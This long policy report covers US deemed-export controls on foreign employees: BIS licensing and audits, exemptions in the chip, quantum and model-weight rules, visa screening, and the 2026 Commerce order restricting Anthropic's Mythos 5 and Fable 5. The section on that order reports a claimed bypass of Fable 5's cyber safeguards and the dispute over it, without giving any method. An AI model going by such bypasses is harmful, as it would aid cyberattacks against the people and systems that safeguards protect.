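BIS seldom refuses a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that in 2020 it denied only 3 of 482 licences to release technology to Chinese nationals. But low denial rates can understate how much the rule restricts hiring. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that firms seldom apply when they expect a denial, and that approval rates often leave out applications that BIS returns without a decision. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied 2 percent of applications across all types of licence and returned 13 percent. Licensing statistics also leave out employers who avoid the process by giving the job to an American.

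### What the auditors found

When BIS approves Lin's licence, it will almost certainly attach security conditions meant to keep her from technology the licence doesn't cover. The company may need a technology control plan to meet them. For most of the rule's history, the government has not systematically checked whether employers comply.

GAO pointed this out in 2002 and recommended a monitoring programme. Commerce's inspector general made the same recommendation in 2004 and called for on-site inspections of every point where a foreign employee could reach the technology. Commerce started a programme in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing other priorities and a lack of money. It still had not replaced the programme when GAO returned to the subject in 2011. Licence conditions can also be weaker than the reviewing departments intended. Officials from those departments told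 GAO in 2025 that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

The auditors worried even more about employers who never applied. From 2004 to 2009 the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for nationals of 13 "countries of concern". Commerce licensed releases to 3,178 people from the same countries, about 0.3 percent as many. GAO thought this might indicate a risk but did not say that the rest were breaking the law. Many of them worked with technology that needed no licence, and Commerce noted that a licence exception covered some releases to nationals of three of the countries.

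GAO's comparison does show that Commerce did not know how many licences it should have been issuing. Commerce could have found out by checking a sample of visa holders' jobs against the control list. GAO recommended roughly that, and Commerce agreed to do it.

Commerce had screened visa applications submitted abroad to find employers who lacked a licence they needed. In fiscal 2001 it screened about 54,000 applications and referred about 160 for follow-up. By fiscal 2009 it was screening only 150, and it referred one. Commerce said that working from leads and intelligence produced better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to show this. The earlier screening had produced only about three referrals per thousand applications. It also missed people like Lin, who are already in the country as students and change to a work visa without applying abroad. GAO had recommended in 2002 that Commerce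 use those change-of-status records, and nine years later Commerce and Homeland Security were still discussing how to share them. The certification on Form I-129, which Homeland Security proposed in 2010, at least makes employers consider whether they need a licence.

Officials from Commerce, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement told GAO that small and medium-sized firms, especially in biotechnology, often did not know the deemed-export rule existed. Yet all three agencies directed most of their outreach at large firms, universities and defence contractors. Commerce planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008, but its budget was cut and it reached about 11 percent of them.

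Some employers applied for licences they did not need. The inspector general had warned in 2004 that officials disagreed about what "use" technology meant, and in 2006 Commerce confirmed that all six activities in the definition had to be present. The National Institutes of Health, following Commerce's guidance, still applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before it told the NIH that it no longer needed to apply.

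Enforcement was light. Over the six years, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorised releases, and the largest fine was $560,000. One company and two individuals lost their export privileges for 20 years. The cases prove that some foreign nationals had obtained controlled technology without a licence, but they are too few to show how often it happened.

A later audit suggests that BIS's decisions on the applications it does receive are sound. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the inspector general checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none of the 76 approvals broke the regulations. The system is weaker before the decision, when it depends on employers knowing the rule, and afterwards, when it depends on them obeying the licence conditions.

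### The 2007 plan to replace the rule

The inspector general also criticized the EAR's nationality test in 2004 and wanted Commerce to consider a person's country of birth as well. Universities and companies objected strongly when Commerce asked for comments in 2005. In 2006, Commerce kept the existing test and set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole policy.

The committee, which included Norman Augustine, the former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reported in December 2007. It thought the controls could do a lot for national security by keeping advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries. But they put burdens on American employers that foreign competitors did not face, and 65 percent of US manufacturers were already reporting shortages of qualified staff, particularly scientists and engineers.

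It proposed replacing the licensing process with a simpler one. The government would cut the list of technologies that required a deemed-export licence to those that mattered most for security. Employers with good internal controls could qualify as "trusted entities" and get lighter treatment. To judge a person's probable loyalties, the government would consider her past citizenships, where she had lived and her other foreign ties, as well as her latest passport.

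Under the plan, a trusted employer working on a technology that was no longer listed could have put Lin to work at once. If the technology stayed on the list, her case might have been harder, because officials would have had to judge her loyalties, and a résumé and a list of publications are poor evidence of loyalty. The plan also did little about the auditors' main worry, since a small company that has never heard of the rule is unlikely to apply for trusted status.

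The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted very little of what was recommended. According to its *Fiscal Year 2008 Annual Report*, it asked for public comments on some of the recommendations. It also set up a new advisory committee on emerging technologies. But employers still apply for individual licences, and the regulation is still based on the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

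### Japan and Australia

Japan has since adopted a test based more on a person's foreign ties than on nationality. Its export law used to treat foreigners as residents once they had lived in Japan for six months or started a job there, and employers needed no licence to share controlled technology with residents inside Japan. Since May 2022 they have needed one if the resident is under strong foreign influence. This covers anyone, including Japanese citizens, who also works for a foreign government or company, gets at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or acts on a foreign government's instructions.

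Australia moved closer to the American model with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which made it an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Australian citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The Act also exempts fundamental research and nationals of about two dozen friendly countries, a list that does not include China.

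If Lin took the same job in Australia, her employer would therefore need a permit. In Japan it would not, as long as she had no second employer abroad and no money or instructions from the Chinese government. The Japanese test is better aimed at people who might pass technology on. It would cover a Japanese professor with a large Chinese government grant, whereas the American rule does not cover an American in the same position. But a passport is easy to check, while Japanese employers mostly have to rely on what their staff declare, and someone secretly working for a foreign government would presumably not declare it.

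## Exempting foreign staff from the chip and model-weight rules

If Lin had joined a team that designs advanced AI chips, her employer could have shown her the designs without a licence, even though AI chips are among the technologies the United States has tried hardest to keep from China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately left foreign staff out of its chip controls. It also exempted most laboratory staff from the control on AI model weights that it wrote in January 2025.

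### The chip controls of October 2022

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* on 7 October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The controls covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's follow-up rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They also covered the software and technology for developing and producing these items, which a chip company's engineers use every day. The US persons rule in the same package restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers, but BIS let American chipmakers go on employing Chinese engineers without a licence.

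Under *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, the chip licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". A deemed reexport is the same kind of release as a deemed export, but outside the United States, for example when a Dutch company shows American technology to a Chinese engineer at its own offices.

The exclusion covers only what Lin learns at work. She would still need a licence to email a chip design to a friend in Shenzhen. The exclusion also would not have helped with her converters, because a different licence requirement covers them.

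The best account of the reasoning is in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (Scott, 2024), an audit by Commerce's inspector general. BIS officials told the auditors that the exclusion was better for national security because the benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals working in the United States would unlawfully pass on controlled technology. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also cleared the decision, after BIS had discussed it with the National Security Council.

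BIS might also have refused licenses for chip engineers much more often than for people like Lin, whose applications it seldom refuses. Its October 2023 update applied a presumption of denial to advanced-chip exports to every country under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. If BIS had treated releases to staff the same way, many Chinese engineers would have lost access to their own projects, whereas Lin only had to wait for permission.

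### The inspector general's objection

On 4 October 2023 the inspector general sent BIS a management alert about the exclusion. The inspector general said BIS had done too little to reduce the risk it had accepted, but did not dispute the judgement about talent. Passing the technology on to China was still illegal, but BIS relied partly on companies to keep track of which foreign nationals could see it. The inspector general asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk of leaks.

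BIS instead asked the public about the exclusion, taking comments until 18 December. Most commenters supported it, warning that a licence requirement would make skilled people much harder to recruit, force companies to take experienced employees off their work, and disrupt project planning. BIS kept the exclusion and told the auditors that, given this support and its original reasons, it did not intend to write a plan. Scott points out that BIS had asked the wrong question for deciding whether to write one, since it had asked whether to license foreign staff, not how to limit leaks without licensing them. The commenters were also probably mostly employers, who would have had to apply for the licences.

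The September 2024 audit repeated the request. BIS replied that companies already had compliance policies, limited access to their technology, vetted employees and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Officials had also argued that companies had good reason to be careful, because a leak could ruin the business or lead to prosecution. BIS described its workshops and seminars for the semiconductor industry and promised more outreach. The inspector general answered that BIS could not know whether the companies' controls worked, because it had no programme to assess them. BIS eventually agreed with the recommendation by email, and the auditors asked for an action plan within 60 days.

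BIS's point about incentives is partly right, since a chip company does not want its designs to reach a Chinese competitor. But the company has less reason to worry about a leak that would help China's military without reducing its own sales, and it may prefer not to tell the government about a leak it finds. Outreach doesn't help much with either problem.

A licence requirement would not have given BIS the assurance the auditors wanted, because the government has seldom checked whether employers obey their licences either. Licensing would have given officials a list of names and a chance to review each person in advance, but BIS would still have had to check what happened inside the company. It could do that without licensing anyone, for example by inspecting a sample of chip companies and comparing their access records with their written policies.

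### A narrower exemption for quantum technology

In September 2024 BIS introduced a narrower exemption from its new controls on quantum computing technology and on the technology for "gate-all-around" transistors, a newer design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Under the eCFR text, a company can share most of this technology with foreign staff from most countries without a licence. The exemption does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country of national security concern or in one under a US arms embargo, such as China.

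The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) softened the licence requirement for foreign staff who already had jobs. If a Chinese physicist was working for an affected quantum company on 6 September 2024, the company can keep sharing the technology with her, including future versions of it. A Chinese physicist hired later needs a licence, and the employer can't count on getting one because BIS presumes denial for exports of the controlled items to countries of concern. The exemption doesn't cover existing Chinese staff who work with gate-all-around technology, for which BIS wrote a separate general licence.

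This arrangement avoids the worst disruption that the chip commenters warned about, because nobody has to leave a project. It works less well for long-term recruitment. It may also discourage existing staff from changing jobs, since the wording doesn't make clear whether physicists keep the exemption when they change employers.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, mostly limited where American AI chips could go. It also added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the control list. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the new entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, counting both initial and later training. It applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers had not published the weights.

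Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for the United States' listed partner countries and for companies headquartered in them, and denial for everyone else. Without an exemption, a laboratory would have needed a licence for every foreign engineer with access to the weight files, including those from Britain or Canada.

The exemption covered "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in the United States or a listed partner country. Unlike the quantum rule, it did not depend on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have worked with its best model's weights without a licence, but a foreign contractor there might have needed one, as might a French engineer in the Californian office of a Brazilian company. BIS also seems to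 have understood "permanent" fairly strictly, because it noted in the quantum rule that the exemption there doesn't use this definition and can include new hires.

The three exemptions compare as follows.

| Technology | Foreign staff who need no licence | Foreign staff who still need one | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment (October 2022) | Everyone | Nobody | Apparently still in force |
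| Quantum technology (September 2024) | Staff from most countries, and Chinese staff already employed by 6 September 2024 | New hires from China and other countries of concern | Apparently still in force |
| Model weights (January 2025) | Permanent regular employees of US and partner-country companies | Other contractors and short-term staff, and employees of companies based elsewhere | Never enforced, and now repealed |

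The weight exemption was less risky than the chip exemption in one respect, since an employee can't memorize a model's weights. It also probably mattered to fewer people than it seems. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. If the same reasoning applies to models, a foreign researcher who only sent prompts to a model would not have received its weights, and so would not have needed the exemption.

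The entry also covered only weights. The new control would not have applied if a foreign employee learned the laboratory's secret training recipe, which is much easier than weights to take to a competitor.

### What is still in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May it announced that it was rescinding the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). No laboratory ever had to apply for a licence under the weight control or rely on the exemption for foreign staff.

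The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, which confused exporters. The rule had moved one of the older chip controls to a different part of the Code, and in May 2026 BIS had to explain that this control still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports of Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption for permanent staff was also still in the Code in June 2026, when Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for its foreign employees.

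The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that this removed the control list entry for model weights. The new rule is already in force, but the public can comment on its additions and revisions until 19 January 2027.

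The chip exemption appears to remain in force after the November rule. BIS's summary of the rule describes new restrictions on overseas data centres and on chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but no change for foreign staff. An investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deleted provisions, and the staff exclusion is not among them. BIS put the restrictions on the five countries in a paragraph that the exclusion already covered. An American chip designer should therefore still be able to show its technology to a Malaysian engineer in Texas without a licence, even if it now needs one to send the same technology to Malaysia.

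### Whether licensing these employees was feasible

The two exemptions are fairly good evidence that officials expected licensing to do serious damage in these fields. The administration wrote some of the strictest technology controls in decades, yet both times it exempted most of the foreign staff concerned. But this was a judgement, and Scott reports the officials' reasons for the chip exclusion without any estimate of how many engineers would have left or how much technology might leak.

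Officials also had practical reasons to hesitate to require licences for foreign staff. Applications for the chip industry's foreign engineers could easily have overwhelmed BIS's small licensing staff. Frontier AI laboratories employ fewer people, so the number of applications would be less of a problem. But these laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, and methods change so quickly that a licence might arrive after the project it was for had ended.

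Licensing is still possible. Employers have obtained licences for people like Lin for decades, and the quantum rule shows that BIS could have drawn a line by nationality and hiring date. For chips, officials rejected licensing everybody, including people already doing the work.

Nobody knows how much technology has leaked through the chip exemption, because BIS had no programme that would have found leaks. The lack of a known disaster is therefore weak evidence that the exemption is safe, just as the Corson panel's failure to find serious losses from universities was weak evidence in 1982. The exemption for model weights never took effect, so it provides no evidence.

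Researchers could eventually learn more from the quantum rule than from either, because it treats similar people differently. If quantum companies hired fewer Chinese physicists after September 2024 while their hiring from exempt countries held steady, the licence requirement would be a likely cause. But its effect would be hard to separate from that of visa policy, which also treats Chinese applicants differently.

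## The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

BIS had spared most foreign staff in its rules on chips and model weights. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had launched the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had intended it only for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 is a version for general use, with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity work.

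The letter, signed by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular items, without publishing a rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

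Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national". The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", so a Chinese researcher with a green card could legally have kept using the models at work, while a British colleague on an H-1B visa would have needed a licence.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The order was workable for employees, who would have been much easier to sort by nationality because an employer has to know which of them need a visa to work.

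Nearly a week later, many Anthropic employees still had little idea of the reasons for the order, according to NDTV, citing *The New York Times*. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff might also lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The dispute over the reasons

Officials explained the order only after it had taken effect. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the fault serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and he described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

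Other officials gave similar accounts. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in July that the aim was to protect infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

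Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the software flaws it had seen found this way were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. The company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. It doubted that any company could make a model impossible to misuse, so it tried to make bypasses narrow or expensive and watched for successful ones. It argued that withdrawing a model over a fault like this would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a clear and fair process for doing so.

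The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controlling any model with a dangerous ability from controlling only models that add to what an adversary can already get. Anthropic's objection relied on the narrower standard, which resembles the Corson panel's requirement that the United States be the only source. The argument for the broader standard is that a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article.

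Outsiders could not settle the factual dispute. Hoefer noted that almost all public information about the order was second-hand and much of it came from people with a stake in the outcome. One security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak", the usual term for a way around a model's safeguards. Politics also made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order.

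None of the officials' explanations concerned Anthropic's employees. The closest thing to a worry about leaks was a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. The letter covered foreign staff because the legal definition of a foreign person includes them, and the episode provides no evidence about whether such staff pass on secrets.

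### How the order ended

Applying for licences would have been slow given BIS's usual delays, so Anthropic negotiated instead. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. Commerce had looked at the risk of diversion, and Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. The letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms.

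On 30 June a third letter removed the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more with the government.

| Date of letter | Anthropic's foreign staff | Foreign staff of approved organisations | Other foreign persons |
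|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 June | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | Licence needed for both models |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Because of the second letter, for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the more dangerous model without a licence but still needed one for the version with extra safeguards. The exemption covered all of these employees at once, Chinese citizens as well as Canadians. If Commerce had been worried about particular people at the company, it would probably have wanted to review them individually first.

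The order most clearly hurt customers and allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Kerry (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that the order would make it harder to persuade other countries to rely on American AI.

The harm to Anthropic's own research is unknown. AI companies don't publish how many foreign researchers they employ, as Just Security notes, so outsiders cannot tell how many people lost access. Both sides had signalled early that they wanted a quick settlement, which gave worried employees a reason to wait. Even if nobody resigned in those 18 days, a permanent rule might still drive researchers away.

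### The legal grounds

The June letter cited two legal authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

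Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone carry out cyberattacks, because the EAR cover some equipment and software used in them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

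The order also treated using a model over the internet as a release of technology. This contradicted BIS's position, set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

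Commerce could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to Harvard Law Review, the argument would probably fail. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

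Foreign staff who work directly with the weights, by contrast, have access to the technology itself, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard weights as the best fit for export law. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for a fairly small group of Anthropic's employees and much weaker for the customers whose misuse the government feared.

Even for those employees, the military-intelligence rule fit poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every nationality. Commerce would have had to explain how showing weights to a Canadian engineer created a risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

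Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure, sending Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other public models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). A licence application for a single engineer like Lin could therefore get more outside review than this order did.

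### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had been building Fable 5 into its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to the company "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export-control statutes allow, and that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

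Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the suit left Commerce's reading of the law untested. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and its *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. A ruling for Legion might not have helped Anthropic's foreign staff much, because Legion's developers used the model remotely and never had its weights.

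### Whether other laboratories could face the same order

According to a report in The Information, relayed by Just Security, US officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all American laboratories from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the proposal out of an executive order on AI in early June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) includes his message and also relies on The Information. The public evidence for the proposal therefore comes largely from one outlet, and it doesn't show how seriously officials took the idea.

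An industry-wide ban would do far more damage than the Anthropic order did. A company could still use American staff and green card holders or apply for licences, but it would have to take many researchers off their own projects while it reorganised. Albergotti (2026) went too far in suggesting on the first night, in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that such a rule might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them. A week before the letter, the administration had taken a milder approach by offering to help willing companies vet their staff.

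Officials have kept the threat of export controls open since June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained the same month that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026).

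*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interviewer from The Information asked Michael in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. On this view, export controls are a way to make companies cooperate, whether or not their foreign staff are a security risk. Frontier laboratories depend so heavily on foreign researchers that a threat to those researchers' access would put strong pressure on the laboratories.

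A published rule would at least tell companies in advance what to expect. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical thresholds for models of concern and place them in the EAR's existing holding category for newly controlled items. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

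## Refusing visas on security grounds

A visa officer decides whether a foreign engineer can come at all, and may have only a few minutes to question her. Export licences control what she may see at work once she arrives. Lin, the chip engineer who needed a licence for her first job, would have met a visa officer years earlier, when she applied for a student visa to start her American doctorate.

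### The technology-transfer ground

US immigration law bars anyone who an officer "knows, or has reasonable ground to believe" is coming to break or evade an export-control law. The illegal purpose can be the person's main one or incidental, according to the State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Regs/Statutes*. The State Department had long refused people for this reason before Congress wrote it into the statute in 1990.

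But the rule covers only illegal transfers. The State Department's *Using the Technology Alert List*, a cable sent to every American embassy and consulate in August 2002, reminded officers that public information and the content of academic courses are generally not controlled. Suppose Lin planned to do publishable research on chips, then go home and work for a Chinese company, using what she had learned. This usually wouldn't break export law, so an officer who knew her whole plan still couldn't refuse her on this ground.

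### The Technology Alert List

Officers use the Technology Alert List, which names sensitive scientific and technical fields, to help identify risky applicants. American officials first used it during the Cold War against visitors from the Soviet Union and other Communist countries, and broadened it in 1996. The 2002 version had 15 categories, from warheads to marine technology. It listed "neural networks" under advanced computing and "artificial intelligence" under robotics. It also included landscape architecture, as part of urban planning, although according to the cable, the field might not be covered by any technology-transfer law.

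The cable suggested posting the list at interview windows. Officers did not have to understand every field on it, but should "shoot for familiarization and listen for key words". The State Department later became more secretive, and its *Technology Alert List* (2010) told staff to keep the list off the public internet. Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to rehearse safe answers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the list is sensible.

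The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes* (2012), part of the manual for visa officers, required officers to refer a case to Washington if the applicant's planned work was in a listed field and might involve an illegal export. Officers had to refer all citizens and employees of states on the US terrorism list who wanted to work in a listed field. For everyone else they could use their judgement, but were to skip referral only when the technology-transfer ground clearly did not apply. Officers had to explain in the referral who was paying for the trip, whom the applicant would visit and how the applicant would use the knowledge afterwards.

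Officers in Beijing told GAO's auditors that they often did not understand the entries on the list. Some did not know whether to refer everyone who worked in advanced wireless communications, even employees of foreign multinationals.

### Visas Mantis and its delays

The security check that follows a referral, Visas Mantis, began in January 1998. The officer temporarily refuses the visa and sends the applicant's details to Washington, where the State Department's nonproliferation bureau and other agencies look for reasons to object. The department's consular bureau collects their answers and advises the officer, who makes the final decision. When GAO studied the process, the Commerce Department received the cases but did not routinely respond, even though it runs the export controls that the applicant might break.

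The State Department could not say how many Mantis checks it made or how long they took. GAO's *Border Security* (2004) therefore used a random sample of checks on science students and scholars from April to June 2003. The average wait was 67 days. The FBI alone took about 29 days to clear a case, and the State Department would not proceed without its answer. About 700 requests sent from Beijing in autumn 2003 never reached the FBI, and officials took about a month to notice.

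By November 2004 the average had fallen to about 15 days, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2005). The most important change was probably a July 2004 agreement that the State Department no longer had to wait for the FBI. This agreement released about 1,000 cases that the FBI had put on hold. The department also assigned five employees full-time to Mantis cases and began tracking the cases electronically. The other agencies agreed to answer within 10 working days instead of 15.

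The 15-day average leaves out cases that were still open, so it probably overstates the improvement. But the backlog also shrank: GAO had earlier counted 410 cases more than 60 days old from just seven embassies and consulates, and by October 2004 there were only 63 in total. GAO did not test whether the faster checks missed dangerous applicants more often.

In February 2005 the government also extended a student's clearance from one year to up to four. The FBI had resisted because it learned from each new check that a foreign scientist was coming and what that person planned to do. It agreed once it got access to the databases that record foreigners' entries and student enrolments. So Mantis was useful to investigators even when the applicant got the visa. Officers submitted roughly 20,000 cases a year, more than half from China, and fewer than 2 percent ended in a refusal.

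### Proclamation 10043

In 2018 a State Department official told the Senate that the department lacked the authority to refuse some Chinese students and researchers it considered risky. President Trump supplied it in May 2020 with the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), which uses the president's general power to suspend the entry of a class of foreigners. It bars a Chinese citizen who meets all of these conditions:

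1. She is applying for an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa.
2. She wants to do research or study above undergraduate level.
3. She gets funding from a Chinese institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or has ever studied, worked or done research there.
4. Her field could contribute to military-civil fusion.

The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as China's effort to acquire foreign technology and divert it to its armed forces. It exempts permanent residents and the spouses of US citizens, and officials can make exceptions in the national interest.

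The officer no longer needs a reason to think the applicant will break the law. If Lin had taken her first degree at Beihang University, which has close ties to China's defence industry, she could have lost her place on an American doctorate for that alone. But the proclamation doesn't apply to work visas, so the same graduate could still take an H-1B job at an American chip company, where she might see unpublished designs that no university group has.

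The government has not published a list of the institutions. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, assumed that the government meant mainly eleven civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which imposes extra export controls on named organisations. The eleven include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry supervises. Using the universities' employment reports, the researchers estimated that 2,847 of the 2019 graduates went straight to further study in the United States. They then raised the estimate to 3,000 to 5,000 students a year to allow for people who had worked first or had other links to the military. That would be 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

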